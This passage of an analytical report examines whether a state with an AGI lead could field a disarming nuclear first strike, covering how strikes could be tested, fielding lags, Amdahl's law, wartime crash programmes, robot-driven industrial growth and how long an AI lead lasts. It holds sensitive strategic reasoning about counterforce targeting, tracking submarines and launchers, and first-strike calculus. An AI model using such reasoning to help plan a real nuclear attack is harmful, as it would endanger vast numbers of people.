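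| Following submarines | Trailing real submarines for months | Whether the trails would hold in a crisis |
| Finding mobile launchers | Predicting positions, then checking them | Countermeasures the rival is saving for war |
| Interception | Shots at the leader's own targets and decoys | The rival's real decoys, and a large salvo |
| Cyberattack on command links | Attacks on a copy of the network | The real network |
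| The whole strike | Exercises and simulations | Hitting every target at nearly the same time |

Tracking is the easiest part of a disarming strike to test. A navy can follow a missile submarine through its patrol and see whether the submarine returns to port when expected. It can do this for months with little sign that it is preparing to strike, and each patrol adds evidence. Launchers allow even more tests. If the leader predicts the positions of 100 launchers every day for a month and checks each prediction with a second sensor, it has 3,000 results, enough in theory to show 99.9 percent reliability.

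But those 3,000 results come from the same 100 launchers, often parked in the same places, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. They also cover only launchers the leader already knows about. To estimate how many it has missed, it could compare two sources. Suppose satellites find 90 launchers, radio intercepts find 80, and 72 appear on both lists. If the two methods miss launchers independently, the total is about

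(90 × 80) ÷ 72 = 100.

The calculation gives 100 launchers and the two lists together contain 98, so about two are missing. But if the rival keeps ten more in tunnels with their radios off, neither method finds them and the calculation still gives 100.

Interception is harder to rehearse because the leader has to build the targets itself. The rival may never have flown its best decoys where foreign radars could see them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy suggests that a state could also add misleading signals to its missile tests to spoil the data that an opponent's AI learns from.

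The leader could not fully rehearse a disarming strike. It could practise the orders and timing on its own side, much as Golden Dome's early tests checked software and links between systems. But moving every submarine and missile crew into position might look like the start of an attack and prompt the rival to disperse its forces or fire first.

### What better simulation could add

AI could learn much more from each test. Bunn and Tsipis note that a flight test records fuel flow, thrust, vibration and the behaviour of the guidance system, and that analysts then study the data for months. A capable AI could do this work in hours and compare the results with every earlier flight. It could also simulate millions of attacks and look for the shared faults most likely to make them fail. The leader might then need dozens of flights rather than hundreds to check its own missiles, because it has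 access to most of the relevant facts about them.

Simulation would help less where facts about the rival's forces are missing. When the United States developed a new warhead for the Minuteman III, the first three tests fell well short of the predicted explosive power, and designers had to change the warhead before it reached full power in the fourth. A better simulation might have caught the mistake, since the designers had full access to their own weapon. A country with an AGI lead has no such access to its rival's silo doors, decoys or command network. If its intelligence about them is wrong, every simulated attack based on that intelligence will repeat the error.

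AI could help collect the missing intelligence, for example by breaking into design files or translating years of intercepted calls. That could remove some unknowns, though the leader would have to judge whether the files were genuine. Lalwani cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that a defender could also use AI to improve its deception. Geist also thinks that some of these search problems may be too hard for any computer to solve. Winter-Levy is not sure he agrees, and it would be unwise for a fast-moving AI leader to rely on such a limit.

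### Acting on weaker proof

Bunn and Tsipis assume that an attacker would plan for the worst plausible outcome, not the average one. This is reasonable in calm times, when the side that is ahead can do nothing. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for several years and never used that advantage to attack the Soviet Union.

In a crisis, doing nothing may also look dangerous. Suppose the rival could land 200 warheads if it fired first, and the leader expects 30 to get through if it strikes first itself. On average, waiting would cost fewer warheads than striking only if the chance of a rival attack was below

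30 ÷ 200 = 15 percent.

A frightened leader might well put the chance of an attack higher than that. On this reasoning, the leader would need only enough evidence that 30 warheads was a fair estimate, not proof of a perfect strike. But if 30 warheads would be almost as catastrophic as 200, as many academics believe, striking first would make sense only for a leader who was nearly certain that the rival was about to attack.

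Sienkiewicz, writing at Harvard, argues that analysts have to assume values for many unknowns to calculate anything, but political leaders considering real nuclear use may not be able to accept the same assumptions. Lalwani likewise doubts that a president would simply believe an AI system's account of where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

President George H. W. Bush publicly announced that the Patriot had made 41 intercepts, and the House committee thought he probably did not know that such claims were false. An AI system's estimate could still mislead some leaders in the same way, especially if their advisers had only hours to check it.

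## Fast takeoff: could AI convert industry faster than a rival responds?

The speed of weapons programmes has so far depended on human engineers and ordinary factories. AGI might speed up both design and production, but in a fast takeoff the AI could improve much sooner than the economy does. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes limits on AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from limits on automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build a factory. A state could have superhuman AI engineers within months and still wait years for the satellites and interceptors they design.

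### Pimpale's two to five years

Pimpale makes the most detailed case for a short fielding lag. His scenario takes place in the mid-2030s, when AI does almost all routine office work and most programming. The AI is not necessarily superintelligent, and people still run the experiments and build the hardware. The leading state uses AI to design weapons, write their software and coordinate several huge projects at once. Pimpale assumes no progress in robotics.

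Pimpale thinks such a state could be ready for a disarming strike two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead. He also gives separate estimates for several of the parts.

| Part | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| New satellites | At least 1–2 years |
| A full system for finding submarines | 2–4 years |
| Missile defences against a weakened retaliation | 3–5 years |
| New submarines | 5–7 years at best |

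The overall range of two to five years probably combines the low estimate for finding submarines with the high estimate for missile defences. A leader that needs both must wait for the slower one, so its range is three to five years. Two years would be enough only for a leader willing to strike before its missile defences were ready. Pimpale calls his analysis qualitative because much of the necessary information is secret, so these figures are judgments rather than the output of a production model.

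His case for a tenfold fall in costs also needs more than cheap research. At the two launch companies he examined, building and launching rockets takes 31 to 51 percent of spending. If AI made everything else free, total costs would still be about a third to a half of their present level. For total costs to fall to a tenth, building and launching costs would also have to fall by 68 to 80 percent.

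Pimpale expects savings there too, because that spending includes engineers' salaries and the price of bought components covers their makers' research. He expects larger savings in defence, where companies do more paperwork and pay more for staff with security clearances. But the companies would still need technicians, materials and machines.

Even if orbiting interceptors became cheap, launching them could take many years. Pimpale thinks AI and mass production might cut the price of each one to about $100,000. A constellation of 100,000 would then cost $10 billion, plus another $10 billion to launch on Starship at $100 per kilogram, which the United States could easily afford. But he assumes each interceptor weighs about a tonne, so launching them all would require 1,000 Starship flights carrying 100 tonnes each. At 50 flights a year, that would take 20 years, and the first interceptors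 would wear out after about five. Finishing within five years would require 200 flights a year, and finishing within one would require about 19 a week.

Pimpale accepts that production is the main uncertainty. Making hundreds of thousands of reliable interceptors depends on factory know-how that nobody has written down, so an AI system cannot simply learn it from text. He expects production and launch rates to determine how soon a state has effective missile defences.

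### A ten-year programme with faster stages

Suppose a weapons programme takes ten years: four for design, two for testing, two for building factories, and two for production and deployment. The table shows how many years the programme would take if AI sped up different stages.

| What AI speeds up | Design | Testing | Factories | Production and deployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
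| Design, tenfold | 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6.4 |
| Design tenfold, the rest twofold | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Everything, tenfold | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

Computer scientists call the principle behind these figures Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

Design is 40 percent of this programme, so making it ten times faster speeds up the whole by

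1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 1.6.

Even if design took no time, the programme would still take six years. Pimpale applies the same law to research, which cannot go faster than people can run the experiments, however capable the AI becomes.

His range of two to five years does not require extreme gains in the physical stages. With design cut to 0.4 years, the other stages would have 4.6 years in a five-year total or 1.6 years in a two-year total, so they would have to go between 1.3 and 3.75 times as fast as before.

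Some companies already build factories that quickly. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that a new factory takes 10 to 12 months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Chinese builders can sometimes finish in six to nine months, and Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight. American companies can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Halving the two years for factories is therefore realistic even with people in charge, at least for products that resemble cars. A tenfold speedup would mean finishing a factory in about ten weeks, much faster than any of these examples.

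A hurried state could also build the factories while engineers were still testing the weapon, which would shorten the 6.4-year programme to 4.4 years without any further help from AI. But testing might then expose a fault after production had begun, as happened with GMD's second kill vehicle.

### What past crash programmes started with

Governments have sometimes produced complicated things very quickly. Three of the best-known American cases all built on a lot of earlier work.

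| Programme | Start | First result | Time | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow Run bomber plant | April 1941 | First complete bomber, September 1942 | 17 months | A bomber that first flew in 1939 |
| Polaris submarine missile | December 1956 | First patrol, November 1960 | 3 years 11 months | Nuclear submarines, including one under construction |
| Operation Warp Speed | May 2020 | First Covid vaccine authorised, December 2020 | 7 months | Vaccines in trials, after years of research on the technology |

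Ford built the Willow Run plant to make the B-24 bomber. Another company had designed the aircraft and was already producing it, so Ford could skip most of the design stage. Ford still needed about three years from groundbreaking to reach a rate of roughly one bomber an hour. Its engineers had to redraw the plans for mass production, make thousands of tools and train a new workforce. AI could have redrawn the plans much faster and helped with training, but Ford would still have needed to make and install the tools.

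The US Navy saved time on Polaris by inserting a missile section into an attack submarine already under construction and by accepting a shorter range for the first missiles than it had wanted. The Navy had a working missile submarine in under four years. This is a better precedent for a fast AI-led programme than Willow Run, because the Navy was developing a new weapon as well as producing it.

Operation Warp Speed is the closest precedent for almost instant design. Moderna and government scientists chose the genetic sequence for their vaccine within days of the virus's sequence becoming public in January 2020. Regulators authorised it 11 months later. Most of that time went on trials, which could not finish until enough volunteers had caught Covid. The government shortened the wait by paying companies to manufacture doses before the trials ended, at the risk of having to throw them away.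 Even so, only about 50 million doses had shipped by the end of January 2021, when the programme had aimed for 300 million.

Denain and Rivière give the growth rates of several wartime industries before and after a sudden rise in demand.

| Product | Yearly growth in output before | Yearly growth in output after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
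| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold |

These rates are much faster than the growth now planned for missile interceptors. If PAC-3 MSE output grew as fast as shell output did, it would rise from 620 a year to 2,000 in a little over two years instead of the planned five years. It would take just over one year at the rate for wartime fighters. A state that treated its programme as a war effort could therefore beat current schedules even without AGI. But most of these industries already had working production lines. Synthetic rubber started from almost nothing, and the United States took four years to build the industry despite enormous government spending.

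### Robots that build factories

A leader might escape these precedents if machines could build the factories. Davidson and Hadshar describe how this could happen in *The Industrial Explosion*. They expect three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. With present physical technology, the whole stock could double about once a year.
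3. Nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost anything that physics allows, makes growth faster still.

Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with the physicist Damon Binder, supports the annual figure. Binder used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast an economy could grow if labour were free. He found that it could double roughly every year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. Davidson and William MacAskill discuss a case for weekly doubling in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

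| Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 6 months | 1.7 years | 5 years |
| 1 week | 23 days | 10 weeks |

If industrial capacity doubled every year, a leader that needed ten times its present capacity would still wait more than three years, about as long as Pimpale expects missile defences to take. If it doubled every week, it would grow a thousandfold in about ten weeks. A rival could hardly change its forces in that time, so the argument from delay would no longer matter. Weekly doubling would require a kind of manufacturing that nobody has built. Bacteria replicate quickly, so physics allows rapid self-replication, but this does not show that anyone could soon design machines that do it and also make rocket motors.

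These calculations also start when capable robots are already common. An AI system able to do every remote job may also be able to operate a robot, as Binder argues in AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, but manufacturers would have to build the robots first. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025.

The nearest limit on humanoid robot production is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Current reducer production could support about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry used reducers. Denain and Rivière think a sudden surge in demand could raise reducer output 10 to 30 times. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable three years after such a surge, and 5 to 10 million plausible. American manufacturing employs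 nearly 13 million people, so that many robots would matter, but most would arrive too late to help a weapons programme that had to finish within three years.

Their forecast may be too slow for a world with AGI, because they assume people run the factories and they leave out robots that help build other robots. AI could also find designs that need fewer reducers. In the first few years, though, the leader would gain more from Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, in which AI tells human workers what to do, because the workers and many of the factories already exist.

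Aschenbrenner's swarms of miniature drones might be ready before his thousands of interceptors. During the war, Ukraine raised production of small attack drones above two million a year, starting in workshops rather than large factories. But a drone small enough to slip into a missile base would be far harder to make than Ukraine's.

*AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain, combines a fast AI takeoff with rapid industrial expansion. American and Chinese AI systems end up directing the construction of robot factories and new weapons. The scenario is a useful account of what might follow if AI removed most obstacles to building, but because it is fiction, it is not evidence that AI would remove them. Both countries also build up at the same time in the scenario, which makes a long one-sided advantage less likely.

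### More research does not always mean more products

The work AI has already sped up is better evidence of how fast it could convert industry. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) describes a weather model that runs 45,000 times as fast as traditional simulations. It also cites the discovery of nearly 400,000 new stable materials, which would have taken about 160 years at the earlier rate of 2,500 a year. Both advances could help weapons designers. But the materials came from computer predictions, and engineers would still have to make a new alloy, test it and find a supplier before using it in a missile.

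Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured a similar gap in software. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Other work, such as reviewing and testing the code, probably held up the releases.

The gap could be larger for weapons, because a missile maker has to build every copy, whereas a software company can copy a finished program for almost nothing. The Next Generation Interceptor is already a partial example, since it is late despite faster digital design.

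But the software results may also understate what AGI could do. Downloads depend on whether people want another program, whereas a government that has ordered a weapon will take as many as factories can make. AGI could also do much of the reviewing, testing and management that current coding tools leave to people. Although the results are good evidence that a huge gain in one task can produce a small gain overall, they are not a reliable way to estimate the overall gain in a future weapons factory.

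Generous and colleagues, who work at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, are more worried about the defender. They think AI will invalidate defence planners' old assumption that science and weapons advance at compatible speeds. The first Columbia-class missile submarine is taking from 2020 to 2031 to build, and even modest changes to a warhead usually take about ten years. If an opponent's AI found a weakness in American forces, the United States might not be able to correct it in time. They suggest preparing a wide variety of weapons that do not share weaknesses, though they admit this could start a destabilising arms race.

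The argument is strongest when the attacker can exploit a weakness without much new equipment. A new way to find submarines with existing sonar would favour the attacker, because the defender might need new submarines to be safe again. A weakness that takes thousands of interceptors to exploit gives the defender much more time to respond.

### Hardware that already exists

A leader would have a shorter wait if it had built the hardware before it had AGI. Suppose it already has the satellites and interceptors and needs only better software, which would normally take a year to write and a year to test. If AI makes the writing ten times faster and the testing twice as fast, the total is

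0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 years, or about seven months.

Engineers can send new software to satellites already in orbit, as they did for the Space Development Agency's first tracking satellites. If Golden Dome had working interceptors in orbit by 2035, a leader that gained AGI that year could try to improve the interceptors' aim and coordination within months.

Software would help some systems much more than others. It could greatly improve midcourse interceptors if their sensors already recorded some difference between warheads and decoys. A boost-phase constellation would still need hundreds of satellites for each missile in a salvo, because software could not move an interceptor into range.

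Starlink could be a useful starting point for radar surveillance. Pimpale notes that its satellites already cover most of the world, carry large amounts of data and can receive weak signals. But they lack a transmitter powerful enough for radar. He suggests that SpaceX could secretly add one to the next generation, or that the satellites could detect echoes of pulses sent from another source.

Adding transmitters would require new satellites, not just a software update. At its 2025 launch rate, SpaceX would need about three and a half years to replace all 11,000 satellites. It could replace a third of them in a little over a year, which might be enough for a partial search. If SpaceX launched the new satellites as part of ordinary replacement before AGI was developed, most of the fielding lag would already be over by then.

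Building early also lets the rival start responding earlier. Russia and China can begin preparing for Golden Dome years before anyone has AGI. The leader gains a window only if the final software improvement is much larger than its rival planned for, which could happen because software is hard to observe.

### How long the AI lead would last

All these estimates assume that the leader keeps its AI advantage while it builds. Pimpale thinks the United States was about seven months ahead of China in 2026, and warns that the order could easily reverse. *AI 2027* puts other companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain, a similar gap, but between companies rather than countries. If the rival reaches the same level of AI seven months after the leader, it may have that AI for years before the leader's weapons work.

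| What AI speeds up | Fielding lag | Time the rival has similar AI before the system works |
|---|---|---|
| Design, tenfold | 77 months | 70 months |
| Design tenfold, the rest twofold | 41 months | 34 months |
| Everything, tenfold | 12 months | 5 months |
| Only new software for existing hardware | 7 months | None |

In the second case, the rival could use comparable AI for almost three years to design decoys, find weaknesses in the leader's system and plan its own production. Even five months might be enough for the rival to install netting or add warheads to its submarine missiles. A short AI lead is therefore most useful to a leader that already has most of the hardware it needs.

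Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a very fast takeoff might catch China unprepared, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. If the takeoff lasted months to years, China would probably have time to notice and respond. It might also expect to catch up quickly, especially if it could steal the leader's models.

But a seven-month gap could matter much more during a takeoff. If AI research went ten times as fast, seven months would bring almost six years of ordinary progress. The leader could use that advantage to interfere with its rival's AI projects and extend its lead. China might also have too few advanced chips to use a stolen model as widely as the United States could. A rival running far fewer copies of a similar AI would do less research and find fewer countermeasures.

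The rival may have an industrial advantage instead. By Denain and Rivière's figures, building a new factory takes two years in the West and six to nine months in China. That difference of 15 to 18 months is more than twice the seven-month AI lead, although the United States could recover much of it by converting existing car plants. In a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence research institute, a former employee of Google and Airbus argues that China is the country best able to combine AI with robotics and build the resulting machines by the million. Davidson and MacAskill also consider whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial race that follows.

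China could also try to slow the leader down. Delaney's list of possible attacks starts with cyberattacks on AI training and sabotage of data centres. It goes on to conventional missile strikes and, at the extreme, nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure or nuclear explosions high above the United States to destroy electronics. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he puts the chance of attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months at 60 percent, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60 percent. Multiplying these gives

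0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent.

The three figures are personal judgments, but even a six-month delay would use up most of a seven-month lead. Pimpale thinks layered cyberattacks might delay the leader by several months. He warns that they have to come early, because a state that has finished training its AI can keep running it with fairly little computing power. Large-scale weapons research would still need many data centres, so later attacks could slow that research, though the leader would keep its AI.

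*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China's own AI industry would help it adapt. Russia would be less able to adapt. Pimpale expects its armed forces to use open-source AI several years behind the leaders. With a 41-month fielding lag, the leader's system might be working before Russia had AI good enough to help it respond. But Russia has more nuclear weapons than China and keeps more of them ready to fire, so it would depend less on new countermeasures at first. It could also seek computing power and advanced models from China, which would have good reason to share them if it feared being the next target.
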